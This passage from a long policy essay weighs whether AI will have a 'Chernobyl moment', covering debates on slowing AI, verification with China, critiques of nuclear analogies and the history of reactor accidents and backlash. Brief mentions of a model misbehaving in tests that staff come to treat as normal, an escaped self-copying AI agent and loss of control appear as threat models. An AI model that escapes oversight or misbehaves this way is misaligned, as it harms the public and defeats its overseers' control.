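Mowshowitz makes a different complaint, that Anthropic's strategy speeds up the race that Anthropic wants to slow. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic builds advanced models carefully and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy its safety practices. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that being in the lead makes the strategy work better but also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices,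 and that even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate". Hinton similarly would rather have the companies slow down than have the more careful one win.

### China and the length of a slowdown

How long a country can slow down on its own depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose the United States leads China by one year and both advance at the same speed. If American companies halve their pace, China catches up after two years. The Americans make one year's progress in that time, so they gain one year for safety work. If they stop completely, China catches up after one year, and they again gain one year. They cannot gain more time than the lead they started with unless China slows down too.

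This explains much of the disagreement between Amodei and those who think he asks for too little. Amodei hopes for a year or two, and supports tighter controls on chips to lengthen the American lead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take "many years", far longer than any lead the United States has. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating a slowdown with China. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If China proved determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

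Lifland's plan risks part of the American lead on negotiations that might fail, while Amodei's relies on researchers solving the main safety problems quickly. Neither Lifland nor Amodei can show that the other's plan is riskier, because nobody knows how long those problems will take to solve.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions how much the lead matters. A slightly better model is not enough for military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, alliances and much else. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. This question is hardest for people who, like Amodei, fear both a Chinese victory and a loss of control, because a country that won the race by building a system it could not control would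 gain very little.

Some Chinese researchers also fear where the race is heading. Those who warned of a Chernobyl moment in Wired's mid-2026 report described much the same danger as their American colleagues. That gives negotiators some common ground, although researchers do not set Chinese policy. Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that by December Amodei was willing to back a pause, but only if it was a global freeze that included China and that others could verify. A week earlier he had called pausing both undesirable and infeasible, so he had either softened his view or been thinking only of a pause that China ignored.

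Verification is difficult because it is unclear what inspectors should measure. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and the equipment that enriches it. In a passage that one of Soares's readers quotes, Yudkowsky points out that AI also depends on software, which can keep getting more efficient without new hardware. He adds that nuclear bombs never produced wealth for their owners, so states had less to lose by limiting them.

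An evaluator working inside an AI company might notice a better algorithm that an inspector who only counted chips would miss. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. A global freeze would require both China and the United States to allow such evaluators into their AI companies.

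## The view that the comparison with Chernobyl misleads

Some people fear a backlash against AI, some think only a disaster will make governments act, and some want to slow AI down before one happens. All of them treat Chernobyl as a rough guide to what might happen. Their critics think it is a poor guide, for reasons that partly conflict. Some say that fear did more damage than the reactors, so the lesson for AI is to resist alarm. Others say that AI has too many uses and too many makers for one accident to discredit it. Still others worry that people who watch for one spectacular failure will overlook harms that build up slowly.

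### Fear as the greater danger

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gives the best-known statement of this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that society should restrain an activity that might do serious harm before science has settled whether it does. He says opponents of nuclear power invented the principle to stop reactors, and calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He expects AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, and concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

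Officials in the Trump administration have said similar things about AI. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and David Sacks complained of a "panic" in September 2026.

Chernobyl provides some evidence for this view. Dimitrios Trichopoulos and colleagues estimated in 1987 that frightened parents in Greece had ended about 2,500 wanted pregnancies after the accident, although the average radiation dose there was no more than people receive from natural sources in a year. Countries that burned coal instead of building reactors had more deaths from air pollution.

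Andreessen's history is less reliable, since scholars usually trace the precautionary principle to West German environmental policy in the early 1970s, when officials were worried mainly about air pollution. The Australian economist Quiggin (2023) replied that Andreessen had also overlooked solar power, the energy technology that best supported his own argument. Its cost had fallen so far that the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of it a year, almost as much as the world's entire nuclear capacity, while new reactors had barely kept pace with closures. The spread of a technology evidently depends on cost as well as fear.

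Rules that respond to public fear can also help an industry grow. In 1923, American stunt pilots known as barnstormers had 179 accidents, which killed 85 people. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes how the pilots opposed federal licences, while aircraft manufacturers asked for safety standards because nobody would buy a ticket for something they associated with death. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, but flying did not become safe quickly. At the accident rate of the late 1920s, today's traffic would produce 20 fatal airliner crashes a day. But the manufacturers were right that they needed public trust, and they did not think regulation would destroy it.

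Precaution has sometimes saved lives, too. *Organizational Risks*, part of a 2023 overview of how AI could cause a catastrophe, lists thalidomide among the products that people wrongly thought safe. Doctors prescribed it for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects. The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence despite its pressure to approve the drug.

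The bigger problem with applying the nuclear lesson to AI is that people can compare their fear of reactors with decades of measurements, because the physics of a reactor does not change. AI models keep becoming more capable, so a good safety record for current models is less reassuring about the ones that will soon replace them. That is why Dario Amodei took the OpenAI breach of July 2026 so seriously, although he admitted that it was "easy to dismiss this incident because no one was hurt", according to Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*.

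Andreessen is right that delay has a downside. If AI would save a million lives a year, a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. The delay would still save more people than it killed if it cut the chance of a disaster with 100 million deaths by more than one percentage point. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the argument that slowing down would lead to deaths leaves out the deaths it might prevent.

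### A technology with many uses

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because almost every industry uses it, for purposes its inventors never considered. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put AI in the same class in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and think ordinary regulation and market pressure can deal with most accidents.

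Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars suggests that the public can tell one company from another. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, and Uber later sold its self-driving unit. Cruise lost its permit in California after one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, and its owner, General Motors, then gave up on the business. The industry survived these accidents, and Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, kept expanding. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety partly explains why the companies fared differently.

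AI also lacks the ready substitute that airships had. Even a country that closed its reactors could supply the same electricity by burning coal or gas. A hospital that reads scans with AI and a bank that uses it to catch fraud would need different replacements, and some users would find none. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) adds that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, while an AI model costs little to copy and distribute once its developer has released it. After thousands of people have copied a model, a government cannot recall it the way it can shut down a reactor.

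This is a good argument against Michael Wooldridge's prediction that AI could go the way of the Hindenburg, but a weaker one against a Chernobyl moment. Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear power, as opposed to nuclear weapons, "the right analogy" for AI accidents. They point out that the harm from reactors was local and set off a backlash that most people think badly limited the technology. They draw the hopeful conclusion that governments have little reason to race each other to deploy unsafe AI, but the same history also supports the people who fear a backlash.

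Cars are also an easy case, because everyone can see whose car hit the pedestrian. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with social media, where researchers still argue over what harm the products do and companies have paid little for it. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They also warn that when many products depend on one model, attackers can exploit the same weakness in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. After a failure like that, the public would have no single product to blame. In November 2026, many people suspected that AI had caused the outages before anyone had named an AI product that might be responsible.

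A disaster could be a Chernobyl moment for AI even if people kept using the technology. Governments could sharply change policy by putting strict limits on the handful of companies that build frontier models, while hospitals and banks kept using the models they already had.

Some of the essay's other assumptions look weaker now. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise when people deploy AI, "not when it is developed". The OpenAI breach ten months later happened during development, though they could reply that better security would have prevented it. They also write that the field is "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself. By September 2026, Amodei was citing AI's growing role in building its successors as his main reason to slow down.

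The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast of slow change in the job market but did not share their calm about AI's dangers. He argued that AI is abnormal because it creates risks that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary limits on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They think such limits would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are only a few months behind the best ones. They argue that governments should instead fund resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes rewards for people who report software flaws, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and help for poorly defended hospitals, schools and power grids.

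Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work, and warn that unless it improves, it will end up taking extraordinary measures that cost more and achieve less. Researchers at CNAS made a similar prediction but recommended different preparations.

### Harms that build up

The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its prospects, as "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that there may be no such moment. She calls Ord's version decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. The process has four stages:

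1. Something small goes wrong. An AI system makes a trading error, for example, or gives out false information.
2. The effects spread, because other systems and institutions depend on the first one.
3. They grow as they spread. Other AI systems build on the false information, or people react to a problem in ways that make it worse.
4. The system reaches a threshold where one more modest shock brings it down.

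Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A country might cope with any one of these problems, but together they could make an ordinary blackout fatal, because people would have no savings to live on and no reason to believe official announcements. Investigators would probably blame the blackout, although the damage that made it fatal had built up over years.

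*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, makes a similar point. It compares AI to nuclear winter, the long cooling and failed harvests that could follow a nuclear war, rather than to the war itself. It warns that treating AI as a sudden, total threat encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

Slow harms can escape attention. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and doctors warned about it within a few years, but the government did not start phasing it out until the 1970s. *Organizational Risks* gives other examples, including asbestos and tobacco. AI has already surprised people. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in their guide that few experts expected chatbots to worsen some users' delusions, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened.

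But a sudden disaster sometimes exposes a slow harm. Coal smoke had been making Londoners ill for centuries when a five-day smog killed thousands in December 1952. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act less than four years later. Governments can also act without a disaster. They agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. In that case, researchers could measure the damage and identify its cause.

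Kasirzadeh's hypothesis lacks a measurement of that kind. She does not set the thresholds and allows for temporary recoveries, so it is hard to say what a country on this path would look like ten years before the collapse. Her thought experiment makes the path believable but does not show how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor also think slow harms deserve more attention than sudden catastrophes, but they doubt that such harms would threaten humanity's survival.

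Her account includes a spectacular event, but it comes at the end, when institutions are too weak to respond. Such a Chernobyl moment would fail the third condition of the test, which is a strong reason not to wait for one. Preparation is still worthwhile, because a country with working hospitals, secure networks and trusted officials would be better protected against both a sudden disaster and the slower decline she describes.

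### Criticism of nuclear comparisons in general

Politicians and company heads have often compared AI to nuclear technology. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Peter Welch said that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a licence and that the same should apply to AI. Sam Altman replied, "I think it's a great analogy", according to the Peace Research Center Prague. The following month, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) complained that such comparisons were distorting the debate about regulation. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that the differences matter more than the similarities, because dozens of companies in many countries develop AI. It recommended agreeing on responsible behaviour instead of trying to lock the technology down.

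AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons why the comparison fails:

- AI has far more uses. The most important product of nuclear science, politically, is a weapon, and reactors supply less than a tenth of the world's energy.
- AI needs no ingredient that governments can control as they control enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China, and better software reduces the need for them.
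- A country either has a nuclear bomb or it does not, and even an old one changes its position in the world. The value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

These are mostly objections to treating AI like nuclear weapons, but Chernobyl was a power station, so only the point about ingredients carries over easily. Governments knew where every Chernobyl-type reactor stood after 1986 and could order changes to each one, but after an AI disaster they might not know who had a copy of the model.

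Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals conceivable, and shows what would not work. The studies closest to Chernobyl, which deal with safety rules within a country, reach some of the most hopeful conclusions. Their recommendations include requiring developers to prove that risks fall below a fixed limit, and reporting accidents and near misses as nuclear plants and airlines do.

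Her defence works well for researchers, who can list the differences when they make the comparison, but less well for a slogan. Someone who hears that AI will have its Chernobyl is likely to picture an explosion rather than a weak regulator or a design fault that the manufacturer had known about for years.

### Challenger, Bhopal and Three Mile Island

*Analysis of key AI analogies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI with seven things, from electricity to aliens, and warns that relying on any one of them creates blind spots. The same applies to accidents. Each of the four most common comparisons captures something that the others miss:

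| Accident | Feature of AI that it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Operators cannot see what a complex system is doing | Engineers understood the physics |
| Bhopal, 1984 | A company in one country can harm bystanders in another | The gas stayed near the factory |
| Challenger, 1986 | Experts know of a flaw, and managers go ahead anyway | One agency controlled every shuttle |
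| Chernobyl, 1986 | Secrecy lets harm spread across borders | A reactor has one main use, and nobody can copy it |

Challenger is probably the best comparison for people who want AI development to become safer and continue. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard, while schoolchildren watched on television because one of the crew was a teacher. A rubber seal had failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at the company that made the rocket boosters had advised against launching, but their managers overruled them. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission, found that some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA grounded the fleet for more than two and a half years, redesigned the boosters and resumed flights.

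An AI company could make the same mistake if its staff repeatedly saw a model misbehave in tests without serious consequences and came to regard that as normal. But nobody could suspend every frontier model the way NASA grounded its shuttles. NASA's repair also did not last, and in 2003 the agency lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after managers had grown used to foam breaking off during launch.

*Organizational Risks* uses Challenger and Chernobyl to argue that catastrophes happen even without competition. Companies were not competing with each other in either case, but people were still in a hurry. NASA was trying to keep to an ambitious launch schedule, and the IAEA's advisers found that the Soviet regulator could not resist pressure for production. An agreement between AI companies to stop racing would therefore not remove every reason to rush.

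Bhopal is the most useful comparison for considering who suffers. The factory belonged to the Indian subsidiary of an American company, Union Carbide, and several of the plant's safety systems were not working on the night of the leak. The victims were mostly poor people who lived nearby. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989, and most of the injured received a few hundred dollars. An AI disaster could similarly harm people in countries that build no frontier models and leave them with little compensation from the foreign company responsible.

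Three Mile Island is the best analogy for how hard it is to know what an AI system is doing. Besides the misleading indicator light, a maintenance tag hid the lights that would have shown the operators that another valve was closed. Engineers could at least work out afterwards what had happened inside the reactor, whereas AI developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour even in hindsight.

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet. It is a closer precedent for an escaped AI agent than any of these accidents, because none of them involved a machine that could copy itself. Morris apparently meant the worm to spread quietly, but a design mistake made it copy itself far too often, and it disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers then online. Nobody tried to close the internet in response, but within weeks the US Defense Department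 had funded the first national emergency response team for computer security.

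## What accidents did to nuclear power and to other technologies

The Morris worm led the United States to create an emergency team for computer security but did not stop the internet from growing. People usually remember nuclear power as the opposite case, a thriving industry that two accidents brought to a halt. Those who fear a backlash against AI often support this view with two figures. Just Security linked Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and reported that after Chernobyl countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants.

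Chernobyl probably reduced reactor construction in much of the world. But American companies had been cancelling reactors for years before Three Mile Island, and several countries kept building them after both accidents.

### Where the 72% and the 90% come from

Both figures probably come from Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist who spent two years building a database of nuclear plant construction and accidents. *Nuclear Inertia* (Fuhrmann, 2011) describes the database, which records when and where countries built plants between 1965 and 2000, along with nearly 75 accidents, many of them little known. The full study, *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann, 2012), covers 129 countries. Fuhrmann concluded that major accidents made construction much less likely, especially in democracies and in countries that had not yet invested in nuclear power.

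He used a logit model, according to Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*. This is a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event from several factors at once. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a country starts building a reactor in a given year, and each x is a factor such as national income or dependence on imported energy. Each b measures how strongly its factor raises or lowers the odds. Such a model usually represents an accident as a factor that equals 0 in the years before it and 1 in the years after.

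A result like "90% less likely" therefore describes a country's chance of starting to build any reactors in a given year. If that chance was 10% before Chernobyl, it would be 1% afterwards. The number of reactors could fall by more or less, because a country that starts ten reactors in one year counts the same as a country that starts one. If the 72% comes from this model, it also describes that chance, so Just Security's phrase "decline in nuclear reactor construction" is not quite accurate.

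A bigger problem is that many other things changed around the same time as the accidents. Oil prices and interest rates rose sharply around 1979. Shortly before Chernobyl, Saudi Arabia tripled its oil output and the price collapsed, which weakened the case for building reactors to save oil. Unless the model includes such changes, its estimate of an accident's effect will also include their effects.

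The economist Csereklyei studied how much reactor capacity 31 countries began to build from 1965 to 2009, controlling for energy use, inflation and interest rates. She detected a worldwide effect from Chernobyl but not from Three Mile Island. The Chernobyl effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. Her data exclude reactors that companies abandoned half-built after Three Mile Island, so she may have missed part of that accident's effect in the United States.

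*Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) looked only at newcomers, examining when each of 79 countries connected its first large reactor to the grid between 1950 and 2018. It found that accidents played a minor role. The main factors were the size of the economy, growth in electricity demand, dependence on imported energy and close ties to a country that sold reactors. By the early 1990s, hardly any country without a reactor had both fast-growing demand and the means to build one. These findings are hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's conclusion that accidents discouraged newcomers most.

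The studies give fairly good evidence that Chernobyl reduced reactor construction worldwide and weak evidence that Three Mile Island did. Neither percentage reliably measures what an accident does to a technology.

### American orders dried up before Three Mile Island

The strongest evidence against blaming the Three Mile Island accident for the decline of American nuclear power is the dates of the cancellations. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) found that about 40% of the reactor cancellations came before 1979. American companies placed their last order in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

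American electricity companies had ordered too many power plants. Until the early 1970s, the country's electricity use grew by about 7% a year, which doubles demand every ten years. After the 1973 oil shock, growth slowed towards 3%, a rate at which doubling takes more than twenty years. Electricity companies normally want 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour of the year. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed above or around 30% until 1984.

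The reactors were also becoming more expensive. Companies had started many of them with as little as a tenth of the design finished, so they had to make costly changes during construction. Then interest rates rose to about 20% around 1980. A company that borrows $1 billion for six years at 8% owes about $1.6 billion at the end. If construction takes ten years and the rate is 15%, it owes about $4 billion. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no accident like Three Mile Island in those years.

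The industry had also lost political support. Until 1975, a single federal agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) argues that people who treat 1979 as the main turning point overlook the earlier break-up of the friendly regulatory arrangements that American nuclear companies had enjoyed since 1954. It also presents evidence that this break-up made plants safer.

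Three Mile Island still hurt the nuclear industry. New safety rules delayed plants under construction and raised their cost, and the public stopped trusting an industry that had promised such an accident could not happen. Some of the 60% of cancellations that came later might not have happened without the accident, but nobody can say how many. Hultman and Koomey add in *Three Mile Island* (2013) that the nuclear industry worldwide faced similar economic trouble before Fukushima. In *The Future of Nuclear Power After Fukushima* (2012), Joskow and Parsons likewise thought that growth in rich countries would have been much slower than enthusiasts forecast even without the tsunami.

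According to *Your Book Review*, an essay on a history of nuclear safety by the US regulator's official historian, American support for nuclear power fell from 70–80% in the early 1970s to below 40% after Three Mile Island. But since the 1990s, support has mostly stayed between 40 and 60%, despite Chernobyl and Fukushima. Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. The low point came five years after Fukushima, when petrol was cheap and few people worried about energy, so the accident may not explain much of the drop.

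### Who stopped and who kept building

Countries reacted very differently to the same accidents:

| Country | First reaction | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Voted in 1980, after Three Mile Island, on how to phase out nuclear power; parliament set 2010 as the end date | Most of its reactors were still running at the end of 2010 |
| Italy | Held a referendum in 1987, after Chernobyl, and closed its four plants | Voted against a return in 2011, three months after Fukushima |
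| Finland | Dropped plans for a new reactor after Chernobyl | Started building one in 2005 |
| France | Carried on after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl | Gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors |
| Ukraine | Restarted the three undamaged reactors at Chernobyl | Closed the last of them in 2000, but still relies heavily on nuclear power |
| Germany | Closed its oldest reactors within days of Fukushima | Closed the last three in 2023 |
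| China | Stopped starting new reactors after Fukushima | Resumed in late 2012 and now builds more than any other country |

China's pause in nuclear construction shows that looking only at the short term can be misleading. UNIDIR's *World nuclear industry* (2012) called it the most spectacular construction freeze of the year, but it ended within months.

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, democracies cut back on new reactors more than other countries did. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares 34 countries before and after the accident. The average democracy added 0.7 to 1.2 fewer reactors a year afterward, depending on the method, while other countries added at most 0.3 fewer. Voters, courts and lobbyists have more ways to obstruct a project in a democracy, and regulators there often changed their requirements after construction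 had begun.

But democracy cannot be the whole explanation, because France and Japan were democracies too and kept building reactors after Chernobyl. Both had little oil or gas of their own. France also had a single state-owned electricity company, which ordered reactors in large batches of the same design. Csereklyei found that countries already building many reactors tended to go on building them. Austria turned against nuclear power without an accident. In November 1978, four months before Three Mile Island, its voters narrowly voted against opening a finished plant.

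Party politics strongly influenced Sweden's decision. Daniel Nohrstedt, a Swedish political scientist whose work Csereklyei summarises, thinks there would have been no referendum without Three Mile Island, but that politicians called it mainly to protect their short-term interests. The government let companies load fuel into new reactors soon afterwards. Chernobyl later brought Sweden some of the worst fallout outside the Soviet Union and much stronger public pressure, but the government did not speed up the phase-out.

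Worldwide, the result was stagnation. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* counts 420 operating reactors in 1989 and 443 in 2019. Some countries that hesitated are now changing their minds for reasons unrelated to safety. GZERO Media (2026) reported in April that dozens of countries were turning to nuclear power after the US-Iran conflict closed a waterway that had carried a fifth of the world's oil and gas. Taiwan was considering reopening a dormant reactor.

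### What the accidents built

The accidents also led to organisations and treaties that made other reactors safer. Three Mile Island prompted the first of these because the industry had missed a clear warning. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Csereklyei notes that engineers there asked for all similar plants to be told, but their request was lost in the administration.

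That first organisation was INPO, the industry's self-policing institute, which company heads founded in December 1979, nine months after the accident. It inspects plants, collects reports of near misses and passes on the lessons. It also grades each plant from 1 to 5 but doesn't publish the grades. Company heads do learn how their rivals have done, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

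INPO's power became clear in the late 1980s at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where the federal regulator had learned that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO had been complaining about the plant for years. In January 1988 its president told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's top executives soon left. By 2000, the typical American reactor had less than one unplanned automatic shutdown a year, down from about seven in 1980. INPO and stricter federal rules both contributed to the decline.

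Chernobyl led governments to adopt two conventions through the IAEA in September 1986, five months after the accident. One requires a country to tell others at once about an accident that could send radioactive material across its borders, which the Soviet Union had failed to do. The other sets out how countries can ask for help and provide it. Governments could agree so quickly partly because neither convention required them to change or close any reactors.

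The Soviet Union and its successors also modified the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors to address what had gone wrong. Csereklyei lists extra neutron absorbers, more highly enriched fuel, a faster shutdown system and a ban on running continuously below 700 megawatts of heat. Eleven of these reactors were still operating when she wrote.

In 1989, nuclear companies from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which brought INPO's idea of inspection by fellow operators to the rest of the world. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety commits governments to keep nuclear regulators separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power and to submit regular safety reports for other countries to question, but it contains no penalties.

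The nuclear industry set up its safety organisations in response to accidents, and each was best prepared for the kind of accident that had led to it. Japan had joined the convention and the owner of the Fukushima plant belonged to WANO, but neither prevented the 2011 disaster. The plant was protected against a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres, and the wave was about 14 metres high. Japanese engineers had worried during construction that the emergency generators stood too low, but the company kept to the American manufacturer's plans. WANO's inspectors had concentrated on how companies ran their plants and paid little attention to design, and the association widened its inspections after the accident.

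### What the retreat cost

Closing reactors, or not building them, has caused deaths. Three groups of economists have tried to estimate how many, and some of their estimates are less reliable because they depend on many more assumptions.

Makarin and colleagues give by far the largest figure, 318 million years of life lost worldwide since 1986. They extended the pre-Chernobyl trend in reactor numbers, which suggested that 389 more plants would have been built, according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. They used satellite measurements to estimate how much nuclear plants reduce air pollution, and converted the difference into life expectancy. That works out to more than 800,000 years of life lost for each missing plant.

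The first step is doubtful because Makarin and colleagues counted reactors when they began operating, but a reactor takes at least five years to build and often more than ten. Most of those that opened in the early 1980s resulted from decisions made before 1979. Worldwide construction starts had already fallen sharply from 1977 on, so the number of new reactors would have dropped in the late 1980s even without Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues say that nobody should take the total literally, and they did not subtract the harm that accidents at the unbuilt plants might have caused.

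Even so, the claim that the retreat did more harm than the accident does not depend on the exact total. If the total were a hundred times too high, the true figure would still be about 3 million years of life lost. Chernobyl's radiation will take about 240,000 years of life if each of the 16,000 cancer deaths that Cardis and colleagues predicted for Europe shortens a life by fifteen years.

Better evidence comes from Germany, where the government shut about half of the country's nuclear capacity after Fukushima. Because those reactors already existed, researchers only had to estimate what would have happened if they had kept running. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, did this by training a computer model on hourly records from power plants. They found that coal plants replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated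 that the added pollution killed roughly 1,100 more people a year and that the total cost to society was about $12 billion a year. Their later published estimate of the cost was lower, at 3 to 8 billion euros.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan closed nearly all its reactors and imported fuel to replace them, which raised electricity prices by up to 38% in some regions. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that people used less heating as a result. In the 21 cities they studied, which had 28% of Japan's population, they estimated that about 1,280 more people died in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the national toll was about 4,600. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* attributes 2,314 deaths to the accident, nearly all from the evacuation rather than radiation.

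Chernobyl may also have made the remaining plants more dangerous. Electricity companies in democracies built few new reactors, so they kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues found that older plants report more accidents. Something similar could happen with AI if a government froze the approval of new models after a disaster. Hospitals and banks would keep using old models, including any with flaws that newer models had fixed.

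The estimates for Germany and Japan also suggest that shutting down systems people already rely on does the most immediate harm. If a government only slowed the development of new AI models, the harm would be more like that of not building new reactors, which is real but very hard to measure.

### Why the death toll is a poor guide

Nobody is known to have died from the radiation released at Three Mile Island, but the accident changed the nuclear industry. In a 1987 article on risk perception, the psychologist Paul Slovic explained that such accidents have "signal value", meaning that people take them as a sign of worse to come. A train crash can kill dozens of people with little effect on how the public feels about trains, because people understand what can go wrong with them. A small accident in a nuclear plant or a genetics laboratory can cause widespread alarm, because people suspect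 that the experts don't fully understand what they are handling.

Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on several scales, and found that two qualities accounted for most of the differences in their ratings. One was dread, which people feel towards hazards that seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic or dangerous to future generations. The other was how new, invisible and poorly understood a hazard seemed. Nuclear power scored very high on both. In one of these surveys, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

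The experts judged each hazard mainly by how many people it killed in a typical year. That makes sense for a hazard with a long record, but it is also reasonable for the public to ask whether a new technology is more dangerous than anyone thought. A near miss can reveal that it is, even if nobody is hurt. Advanced AI is unfamiliar, hard to see into and possibly hard to control, so an accident that killed only a few people could have a very high signal value.

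By contrast, the deadliest accident in the history of electricity did not stop China from building dams. The country's Banqiao dam collapsed during a typhoon in 1975. Estimates of the death toll run from 26,000 to more than 200,000, and according to Our World in Data, this one event accounts for almost all of hydropower's recorded deaths since 1965. China went on to build more large dams than any other country. Floods are a familiar danger, and the authorities kept the scale of the disaster quiet for years.

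In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland made publicity part of his definition of a focusing event, which he described as a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at virtually the same time. The explosion of a Soviet nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym in 1957 was a more serious accident than Three Mile Island on the IAEA's scale, but it did not become a focusing event. It happened at a secret military site and received very little news coverage.

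Birkland studied what witnesses told Congress after hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Oil spills had a strong effect on policy because environmental groups were ready to use them. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Hurricanes did much more damage but changed policy less, partly because no organised group was pressing for better protection against them.

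John Kingdon had described the same process in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with officials and others in Washington. He thought a major change in policy usually requires three things at once: a problem that people notice, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood. When all three are present, a "policy window" opens, and it may close within months. A disaster makes people notice a problem and often makes the political mood more favourable, but it does not supply a proposal, so the people who benefit are usually those who already had one.

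Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, American fossil fuel companies increased their political donations by about 40% in the 1986 election cycle, relative to other companies. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, especially in close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to attack nuclear energy much more often, while those sponsored by other unions did not. The donations may not have changed anyone's mind, since companies may have given to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. Still, the findings show that a backlash can come from organised groups using an accident to win an argument they started years before, as well as from frightened voters.

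### Thalidomide, airships and driverless cars

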